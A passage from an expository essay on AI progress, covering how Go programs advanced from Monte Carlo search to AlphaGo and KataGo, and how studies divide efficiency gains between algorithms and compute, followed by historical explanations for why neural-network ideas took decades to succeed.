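Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo, from 1996, used a more elaborate network that also predicted which groups of stones would connect. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) put NeuroGo's level on the full board at around 13 kyu, far below a strong amateur.

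### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs improved much faster once researchers stopped looking for a formula to judge positions. Scoring a finished game is easy, so a program can judge a position by playing it out to the end many times with partly random moves and counting the wins. Bernd Brügmann had tried a version of this in 1993. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom combined these games with a search tree that grows towards the most promising moves.

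Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring moves down the tree. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the program finishes the game with fast, partly random moves, which is called a rollout. It then records the result for every move on the path and adds one new position to the tree.

The usual score, from a 2006 method by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, is

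W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is how many of them ended in a win, T is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and C is a constant. Suppose T is 100 and C is 1. A move with 54 wins in 90 tries scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83, and a move with 4 wins in 10 tries scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The program tries the second move next, since its poor record could still be bad luck. With more tries the second term shrinks, and the program concentrates on moves that really do win.

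Before 2006 the best programs on KGS had reached 6 kyu. By about 2012, Zen had used Monte Carlo tree search, without a neural network, to reach 4 dan, which was nine ranks higher and in the top 5% of players there.

Faster computers helped, since more simulations give better estimates. The program MoGo ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer. But extra processors were less useful than extra speed, because simulations that run at the same time cannot be guided by one another's results. Maddison and colleagues credited most of the later progress to better Go knowledge, such as patterns from expert games, that the programs used to decide which moves to try first.

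### Predicting expert moves

A program that can guess where an expert would play can ignore most of the 250 legal moves. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a convolutional network with one hidden layer to predict expert moves. It chose the expert's move 34.6% of the time, about as often as the best pattern-based systems, but could not play a reasonable game.

Two groups returned to the idea in December 2014. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network for four days on one GPU. Maddison's group, which had two of its four members at DeepMind, trained a 12-layer network on 50 GPUs. The table gives the share of expert moves that each system predicted. The collections of games differ, so small gaps between these shares mean little.

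| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Patterns from expert games | 35% |
| 2008 | Convolutional network, one hidden layer | 34.6% |
| 2013 | Hand-designed features | 40.9% |
| 2014 | Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | 44.4% |
| 2014 | Maddison and colleagues, 12 layers | 55.2% |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, 13 layers | 57.0% |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero's network, trained on human games | 60.4% |

Maddison and colleagues also trained smaller versions of their network on the same data and had each play GnuGo, a traditional program, without looking ahead.

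| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The smallest network was only slightly more accurate than the one from 2008 and played nearly as weakly. The largest used about 90 times as much arithmetic per position. The method hardly changed between these rows, so the improvement came from more computing power. Rectified units don't explain it, since Clark and Storkey found them only slightly better than the older tanh units.

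A Go position is equivalent to its mirror image, so Clark and Storkey saved compute by forcing their network's weights to be symmetrical. Without this constraint, the accuracy of a medium-sized network fell from 36.8% to 35.0%. But when Maddison's group tried a similar method, it raised the accuracy of a three-layer network by one percentage point and didn't improve a six-layer one. AlphaGo's developers found that it made large networks worse. With enough compute, a network could learn both the symmetry and the exceptions to it.

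The 11-point gap between the two 2014 networks makes size look more important than it was. Clark and Storkey deliberately left out the previous moves because experts often reply close to the last stone, and a network might learn that habit instead of how to read the board. AlphaGo's developers later tested different inputs on a network of fixed size. Adding recent moves to the stone positions raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 54.7%, but in games without search, its win rate against the standard network rose only from 25% to 30%. Clark and Storkey's suspicion was largely right, and accuracy is an imperfect measure of playing strength.

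### AlphaGo's two networks

Given a position, AlphaGo's policy network gives a probability for each move, and its value network predicts the winner. DeepMind trained them in three stages, each on 50 GPUs.

| Stage | Training material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network imitates strong amateurs | 28.4 million positions from KGS | 3 weeks |
| Policy network improves by playing earlier versions of itself | 1.28 million games | 1 day |
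| Value network learns to predict the winner | over 30 million positions from self-play | 1 week |

In the second stage, the program changes each weight in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂w

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the move it played, and z is 1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost. This makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. Many individual corrections are wrong, because winners also make mistakes, but over a million games the good moves win more often. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. With no search, it also beat Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, in 85%.

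Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on all the positions from the KGS games, but it performed poorly on new positions, with a mean squared error of 0.37 compared with 0.19 on the training positions. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise the result of each game.

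The solution was to take only one position from each game, which required over 30 million games. No such collection existed, so the policy network generated the games by playing against itself. In each game, the imitation network played a randomly chosen number of moves, the next move was completely random, and the stronger network played the rest. The position just after the random move went into the training set. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

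This was a simple statistical idea, but it required a lot of computing power. By a rough count, running the network for every move of 30 million games takes about 20 billion billion operations, more than the 15 billion billion needed to train the value network on the results. All the stages together take about 80 billion billion, or 170 times the total for AlexNet.

### How the search uses them

AlphaGo follows the same steps as other Monte Carlo programs, but it chooses moves within the tree by the highest value of

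Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of simulations through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and T and N count simulations as before. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position, and c is 5, as it was in AlphaGo. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.5. A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 15, which falls to 0.5 only after 29 tries. The search therefore spends most of its time on moves an expert might play, but it can still find others.

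AlphaGo scores each position at the edge of its search tree by averaging the value network's prediction and the result of one rollout. If the network predicts 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the position scores −0.3. The rollouts use a much simpler move predictor than the policy network. It is right only 24% of the time, but takes 2 microseconds instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

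A single run of the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by the full policy network, and it required 1/15,000 as much computation.

The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that the reason was that humans consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrated on the one it rated highest.

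### Ratings with parts removed

The next table shows how AlphaGo performed without one or more components. Every version ran on the same machine, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and had five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used a simple pattern-based move predictor in the search tree instead.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
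| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

The best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had ratings of 1,929 and 1,888. Adding the policy network to a version that used only rollouts raised its rating by 959 points, adding the value network raised it by 620, and adding both raised it by 1,433. The combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two networks did mostly different jobs. Removing the older rollout method from the full program lowered its rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did.

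With rollouts alone, AlphaGo was almost 500 rating points weaker than Crazy Stone, another Monte Carlo program, because it contained less hand-coded Go knowledge. Adding the networks more than made up the difference. This isn't quite a comparison at fixed compute, because the networks used eight GPUs that the rollout-only version left idle.

### Ratings with more processors

DeepMind also varied the hardware, with two seconds per move.

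| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games in October 2015. Fan Hui, whose rating was 2,908, won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

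A second GPU added 557 points, but the next two added only 112 and the next four 40. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points, or about 54 for each doubling. The second GPU probably helped so much because one GPU could not keep up with 40 simultaneous lines of search, so the program often had to continue without the networks' output.

### A sudden leap or a bigger budget?

The president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength", and DeepMind wrote that experts had thought such a result was at least a decade away. These comments suggest that a new algorithm broke the trend, and that forecasters who extrapolated from past progress would not have predicted it.

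In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's improvement over earlier programs came from resources. AlphaGo used more hardware than any earlier Go program he knew of. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games. Brundage noted that AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone with one GPU, and that hardware alone had taken it from amateur to professional level. He concluded that the victory should be somewhat less surprising, though he still thought it impressive.

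DeepMind's figures partly support him. The match version was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone. Of these, 250 came from using a cluster instead of one machine, and 709 came from using eight GPUs instead of one. The remaining 252 points are still enough to win 81% of games.

But this way of dividing the credit gives hardware too much of it. AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 809 points on a machine with only two GPUs, so it did not need a huge cluster to be far ahead. Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on a GPU. Most of the 709 points required both the networks and the chips, much like the joint gains in the SAT experiment. Brundage also wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search, but the version without search was 412 points weaker than Crazy Stone. He seems to have been thinking of a version that lacked only rollouts.

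His point about hardware is stronger for training than for play. All the versions in DeepMind's tests used networks that had taken four GPU-years to train, not counting the self-play games, while Clark and Storkey's network had taken four GPU-days. Nobody tested AlphaGo with networks trained using little computing power, which would have been the most useful experiment for settling the argument.

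Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends on which period's trend one extends. Its lead of 1,211 points equals a little over five amateur ranks. Monte Carlo programs had gained nine ranks in the six years or so after 2006, and at that pace five more would have taken three to four years. Extrapolating from the data available in 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only about a year too early. But progress then slowed, with the best programs going from 4 dan around 2012 to 6 dan in 2015. At that pace, gaining AlphaGo's lead would have taken eight to ten years, close to the decade in DeepMind's account.

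Other programs were also improving quickly by the end of 2015. Facebook's program, which combined a convolutional network with tree search, had gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly with the help of neural networks. The break in the trend therefore came from deep networks in general and had started before the match. AlphaGo took this approach further, with more resources and a value network.

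### Later programs as controls

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Its successors were stronger and used much less hardware during play.

| Program | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
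| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | one run per move | 3,055 |

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trained AlphaGo Zero entirely by self-play, starting from random moves. For each position in these games, the program runs a search guided by its neural network, then trains the network to predict the search's choice of move and the eventual winner. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

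One of Brundage's questions was how much AlphaGo depended on the human games it trained on. A network trained on human games was at first stronger than an identical one that taught itself, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours of training.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also separated the effect of the network's design from that of the training method. They trained four networks on the same self-play games and gave each the same search and five seconds per move. Using residual connections instead of AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because one network takes less time to run than two. Together, these changes added about as many points as AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone. The residual network was also deeper, so some of its advantage may come from extra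 compute in training.

With AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind moved much of the computation from playing to training but did not reduce the total. The strongest version played 29 million games against itself over 40 days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Assuming 200 moves per game and one run of the network per simulation, these games took thousands of times as much arithmetic as training AlphaGo's networks in 2015.

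In 2021 Andy Jones measured this trade-off between training and search in Hex, a simpler board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained many small versions of AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and varied how much each could search. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. His boards were no larger than 9 × 9, so the exact rate may not hold for Go. But AlphaGo Zero's network without search came within 89 Elo points of a program that had needed 176 GPUs to play, which is consistent with his finding.

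Better methods soon reduced the computing power needed for training too. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared his program KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method. ELF OpenGo trained for about 74 GPU-years. KataGo became stronger after 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of GPU, about one-fiftieth as much.

One of KataGo's improvements was to search thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. The quick searches let it finish more games, which the value part of the network needs because it learns from their results. The policy part learns by imitating the thorough searches. This suits Go, but *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that chess may need a different balance.

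KataGo also learned to predict the final owner of every point on the board, as the 1994 network had done. Wu gives much the same reason, that the loss of a game does not by itself show which part of the board the network misjudged. The idea still helped a network thousands of times larger that played at close to the level of human professionals.

### What the four tests show for Go

AlphaGo first beat a professional 21 years after the convolutional network of 1994 and nine years after the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search. A lack of data was not the main reason for the delay. Sutskever and Nair already had a large collection of professional games in 2008, and DeepMind generated the games for its value network by computer.

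Most of the progress in predicting moves came from running the old method on new hardware. A small network in 2014 predicted moves little better than the 2008 network, but the same design with 90 times the arithmetic matched a 6-dan human. A move predictor alone was not enough to beat a professional, however. Without search, AlphaGo's policy network was weaker than the best Monte Carlo programs, which had come from an algorithmic advance.

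Old hardware was too slow for AlphaGo. One run of the policy network takes about 2.8 billion operations, so a 1997 machine would have needed 28 seconds per position. Even on AlexNet's two GPUs, training would have taken about two and a half years. Later methods would have reduced the computing power needed. If DeepMind's GPUs in 2015 were ten times slower than KataGo's, 50 of them could still have trained KataGo in under four months, so the hardware DeepMind used against Fan Hui could probably have trained a superhuman program.

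Both new networks contributed a great deal to AlphaGo's strength at the scale DeepMind used. Removing the policy network lowered its rating by 813 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. AlphaGo therefore depended on both new algorithms and more computing power. The policy network came mainly from more computing power, while the value network and its use in the search were new algorithmic ideas that became practical only with a large amount of it.

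## Measurements across the whole field

The evidence so far on each milestone comes from a few experiments on one system or a small family of systems. Other researchers have pooled results from dozens or hundreds of systems to estimate how fast methods improved on average. Most of their data come from after 2016, but some cover the years when the milestones appeared.

### Separating methods from compute

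The usual measure of progress in methods is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. If an old network needs 100 units of compute to reach 10% error and a new one needs 25, the gain is 4. A group using the new method with 25 units of compute has an "effective compute" of 100.

One way to track this gain is to choose a fixed level of performance, such as AlexNet's error on ImageNet, and record how much compute later systems need to reach it. The other is to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates error to compute, with an added term for the date. In its simplest form,

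error = A × C^(−α) × e^(−g × t)

where C is compute, t is time in years and A is a constant. The exponent α describes how fast the error falls as compute grows, and g describes how fast it falls from year to year at the same compute. One year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/α).

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a more elaborate formula of this kind to ImageNet results, with separate terms for compute and data. Its main estimates were α = 0.154 and g = 0.159, so a year of algorithmic progress had the same effect as using about 2.8 times as much compute.

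Neither approach settles how to divide the credit for a particular improvement, because each input's contribution depends on which is changed first. In the SAT experiment described earlier, switching to the 2019 computer first adds 20 solved problems, and the new software then adds 102. In the opposite order, software adds 33 and hardware adds 89. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives software 67.5 problems and hardware 54.5, or 55% and 45% of the gain. These shares always add up to the whole gain, but they don't show how much of it required both inputs.

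### Six domains, then ImageNet

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered SAT solving, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the data were often noisy, and better algorithms produced gains roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

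Later studies of older kinds of software found a similar balance between hardware and algorithms. Thorsten Koch's group compared programs for linear optimisation from about 2001 and 2020. Computers had become about 20 times faster, while the algorithms had become nine times faster on ordinary problems and 50 times faster on problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Tom Adamczewski estimated that hardware had mattered about twice as much as software in computer chess.

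Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the fixed-performance method to neural networks in 2020. They retrained 15 popular image networks with few adjustments and measured how much compute was needed to match AlexNet. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. If the rate was steady, it had fallen about ninefold by the end of 2016.

Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress. They extended an earlier collection of 124 image-recognition systems and estimated that better methods halved the required compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement between pairs of well-known systems.

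| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 50-layer residual network (2015) | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNeXt-101, a later residual design (2016) | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-H/14, a large image Transformer (2020) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| 50-layer residual network (2015) | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 35% | 43% | 21% |

Over the whole period, compute and algorithms contributed about equally, and data contributed much less. Before 2017, algorithms contributed about twice as much as compute. Data contributed nothing in those years because the networks all trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

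The pre-2017 figures are less reliable than they look because the formula assumes that methods improved at the same rate every year, and most of the systems in the collection are from later years. The 65% figure for 2012 to 2015 therefore partly reflects the rate of improvement after 2016. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they can't tell from their data whether the pace was constant.

Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that the result of the fixed-performance method depends heavily on the level chosen. In their illustration, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and only 0.7 months for 88%. Early networks can reach an easy level with moderately more compute, but they might never reach a hard one, which makes newer methods look almost infinitely better at that level. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress. It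 can't be the main reason, because AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, and near that level Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is still less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

Florian Dorner estimated in 2021 that the amount of play needed to reach a given score on Atari and similar tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. This measures data, not compute, and EfficientZero showed that the two can diverge.

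### Language models

For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models, 231 of which had enough information to use. Each model had a score for predicting the next word in newspaper or Wikipedia text. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the scaling law by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5–14.3 months. Combining the ten best versions widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months.

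At this rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, while the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold estimate because no pair of systems in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Data from before 2017 are sparse. When the researchers allowed the rate of progress to change at the start of 2017, they estimated a much slower rate before that date than after it. Later cutoff years made little difference, and the researchers did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

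They also broke down the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM. More training data accounted for 47%, larger networks for 13%, better use of data for 36% and better use of weights for 5%. Scale contributed about 59% and methods 41%. "Better use of data" includes cleaner data, because the formula can't separate the effect of a better learning method from that of better text.

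In the same table, methods account for only 21% of the improvement between the 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer, which is surprisingly little for a design that took over the field. The formula uses each system's date, size and data but not its design, so the 21% reflects two years of average progress, however large the actual step was. The 41% for 2012 to 2016 likewise reflects four years of average progress and was not measured by testing the LSTM.

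When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the Transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Hernandez and Brown had found a much larger gain in translation, where a 2017 Transformer matched the 2014 system of Sutskever and colleagues with 61 times less compute. Some of that gain must have come from attention, which had already improved recurrent translation models in 2014.

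All these formulas treat progress as a parallel shift, in which a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. A new method could also change the exponent α, so that the saving would vary with scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions with changing exponents, which fitted almost as well as the preferred one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress across many tests, also assumes a parallel shift. It notes that checking this would require measuring the gain at several fixed amounts of compute.

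### Retraining the older designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues built a small modern Transformer, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to predict text as well as the original.

| Change, tested on its own | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87 |
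| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode each word's position | 1.44 |
| Gated units | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reversing all four improvements other than the optimiser. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the measured difference was a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the original Model T. Even the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale.

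They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 20 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. By the rule of six operations per weight, the largest runs took about 2 × 10^17 operations, less than half of AlexNet's total. The measure of error was the loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the word that actually comes next. After subtracting 1.9, an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, the best results followed these lines:

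Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents adds up as compute grows. Ten times more compute lowers the Transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match the Transformer's 19% reduction, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29 at 2.5. Extending the lines to the compute of notable systems in 2017 gives a gain of about 77, reasonably close to the factor of 61 for translation.

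The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimiser also made little difference to it. Most of the smaller improvements therefore seem to reduce the computing power needed by about the same factor at every scale.

The gain from one other change also depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan's group at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger networks. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published scaling law that the benefit of this correction is small at the scales Kaplan's group tested and grows for larger models.

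| Source of the gain, extrapolated to 2023 compute | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7 |
| All other changes, including a published estimate of 2 for one design they did not test | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this total and the first two rows together for 88%. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a figure of 22,000, which is 6.5 times this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, ways of splitting text into pieces, many small improvements or errors in their own exponents might explain the gap.

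The extrapolation is long, from 2 × 10^17 operations to 1.3 × 10^22, and the total is sensitive to the exponents. If the measured loss at 10^16 operations is held fixed, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The first version of the study extrapolated to 2025 compute, as MIT FutureTech explains in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and reached a higher total of more than 20,000.

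Uneven tuning is another weakness. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap. They also left out later variants such as xLSTM. Hochreiter's group reports that xLSTM scales well against the Transformer, so the lower exponent may apply only to the standard LSTM, not to all recurrent networks.

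### An algorithmic advance that grows with compute

The Transformer beats the LSTM at any fixed amount of compute in the tested range, so it is an algorithmic advance by the definition used for the six milestones. But most of its estimated gain at 2023 scale appeared after 2017, when developers trained a largely unchanged design with much more compute, so that growth fits the definition of a compute advance.

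Steven Byrnes illustrates the problem with an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Suppose the Transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves any algorithm in between. A formula with a date term would still show a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year. Byrnes therefore regards the eight-month halving time as mostly an artefact of the method.

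The measured rate also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but relative to a standard Transformer it stays at a constant factor of 2.

Holding compute fixed removes much of the apparent progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two totals from the first version of the study. The gain is 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute until 2025, but 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the smaller gain still comes from the switch to the Transformer. In the revised study, the gain at 10^16 operations could be as low as 20-fold, compared with 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law.

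If the lines are extended to smaller amounts of compute, the LSTM and the Transformer perform equally well at about 10^13 operations, roughly a day's work for a 1997 machine. This is well below the range Gundlach's group fitted, so the exact number is unreliable. But Karpathy got a similar result when he gave a miniature image Transformer the same compute as the 1989 digit reader, and it performed poorly. A researcher in the 1990s who had thought of the Transformer might have tested it, seen no benefit and dropped it.

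### Disputes about the estimates

In 2025, Parker Whitfill objected that a formula with a date term assumes that everyone who trains a system in a given year uses equally good methods, which is clearly false. For example, if low-budget systems get published only when they are unusually efficient, the formula will underestimate the value of compute and credit too much to the date. The opposite error occurs if the groups with the largest budgets also have the best methods.

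Anson Ho, lead author of the language-model study, wrote in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that progress might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At a ninth of the rate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Ho also reported that Whitfill had found an error in the study's code. Correcting it hardly changed the central estimate, but an analysis of updated data gave a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold progress a year.

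Ho still thinks that methods and data together improve efficiency several-fold each year. He finds the evidence for scale dependence suggestive but is wary of relying too heavily on a single study that extrapolates so far from small experiments. He and Byrnes both attribute much of the improvement to better training data. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He says that he is not an expert and wrote the essay quickly, but the small-scale experiments by Gundlach's group support his estimate.

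There is also evidence that scale matters more than Gundlach and colleagues allowed. They treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past algorithms favoured large scale but offer another explanation. Researchers expected more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, and they could not have tested large-scale methods without large machines. Economists call this directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers might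 turn to small-scale methods and find more of them than the past record suggests.

Some earlier cases support this idea. The 1997 LSTM, Karpathy's improvements to the 1989 digit reader and KataGo all got much more out of a little compute than earlier methods had. The experiments by Gundlach's group are only weak evidence against it, because they mostly tested methods that developers of large models had adopted. Methods designed for small budgets might have done better at small scale. But university researchers have worked on language models with small budgets for years, and no comparable small-scale breakthrough has appeared in these estimates.

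Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that current estimates of efficiency progress still differ by a factor of ten.

### What the measures leave out

All these estimates count arithmetic operations, not the time they take, so they exclude the time a Transformer saves over an LSTM by processing a whole text in parallel. Like the compute counts described earlier, they also exclude failed designs and tuning.

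A more basic problem, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, is that a compute-equivalent gain is undefined if the old method's performance levels off, even with more compute, before it matches the new method's result. Several older methods seem to have had this limit, such as conventional tanh networks on long delays and very deep networks without residual connections. Nobody can say how much more compute they would have needed to match the newer methods, or whether any amount would have been enough.

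Most of the milestones were first successes of this kind, and the field-wide measurements begin after the first success. The 44-fold saving on ImageNet, for instance, is the reduction in computing needed to repeat AlexNet's result. It doesn't measure the contributions of the convolutional network, the GPUs or the labelled photographs that made AlexNet possible. The language-model data start in 2012, fifteen years after the LSTM first carried information across a thousand steps.

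## Why the ideas waited: four explanations

The field-wide measurements start too late to explain why some methods produced their best-known results so long after they were invented. Q-learning was 24 years old when DeepMind applied it to Atari games, and the trained convolutional network was 23 years old when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. LSTMs were 16 or 17 years old when they produced their speech and translation results. People who have studied these delays mostly blame a shortage of one of four things: computing power, cheap experiments, data, or chips that suited neural networks. A rival view is that too few people believed in neural networks to fund and work on them.

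### Computers were too slow

Schmidhuber's group in Munich published early versions of several now-famous ideas in 1990 and 1991, including pretraining, fast weights and distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. "Back then, few people were interested," Schmidhuber recalls. In the section "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" of his history of the field, he estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's Z3 performed about one operation per second. At that rate, a calculation in 1991 cost a million times as much as in 2021.

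If slow computers were the only problem, an old idea should succeed with little change soon after hardware becomes cheap enough. LSTM translation fits this explanation well. Schmidhuber thinks computing still had to become 1,000 times cheaper after 2001, which takes fifteen years at the rate he assumes, and Google's system appeared in 2016. Fast weights fit less well, because they lacked the softmax that lets a Transformer single out one item among many. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier objects that publishing an idea in a 1991 report is different from making it work reliably at scale, but adds that it would be unfair to judge those reports as if their authors had had modern hardware.

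Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge, and by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves building in knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps for a while, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the added computing power overtakes the specialised one.

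One of Sutton's examples is chess. Most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov in 1997. Another is a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, where statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He sees the same pattern in Go and image recognition. On this view, neural networks had to wait because specialised methods were better on the computers of the time.

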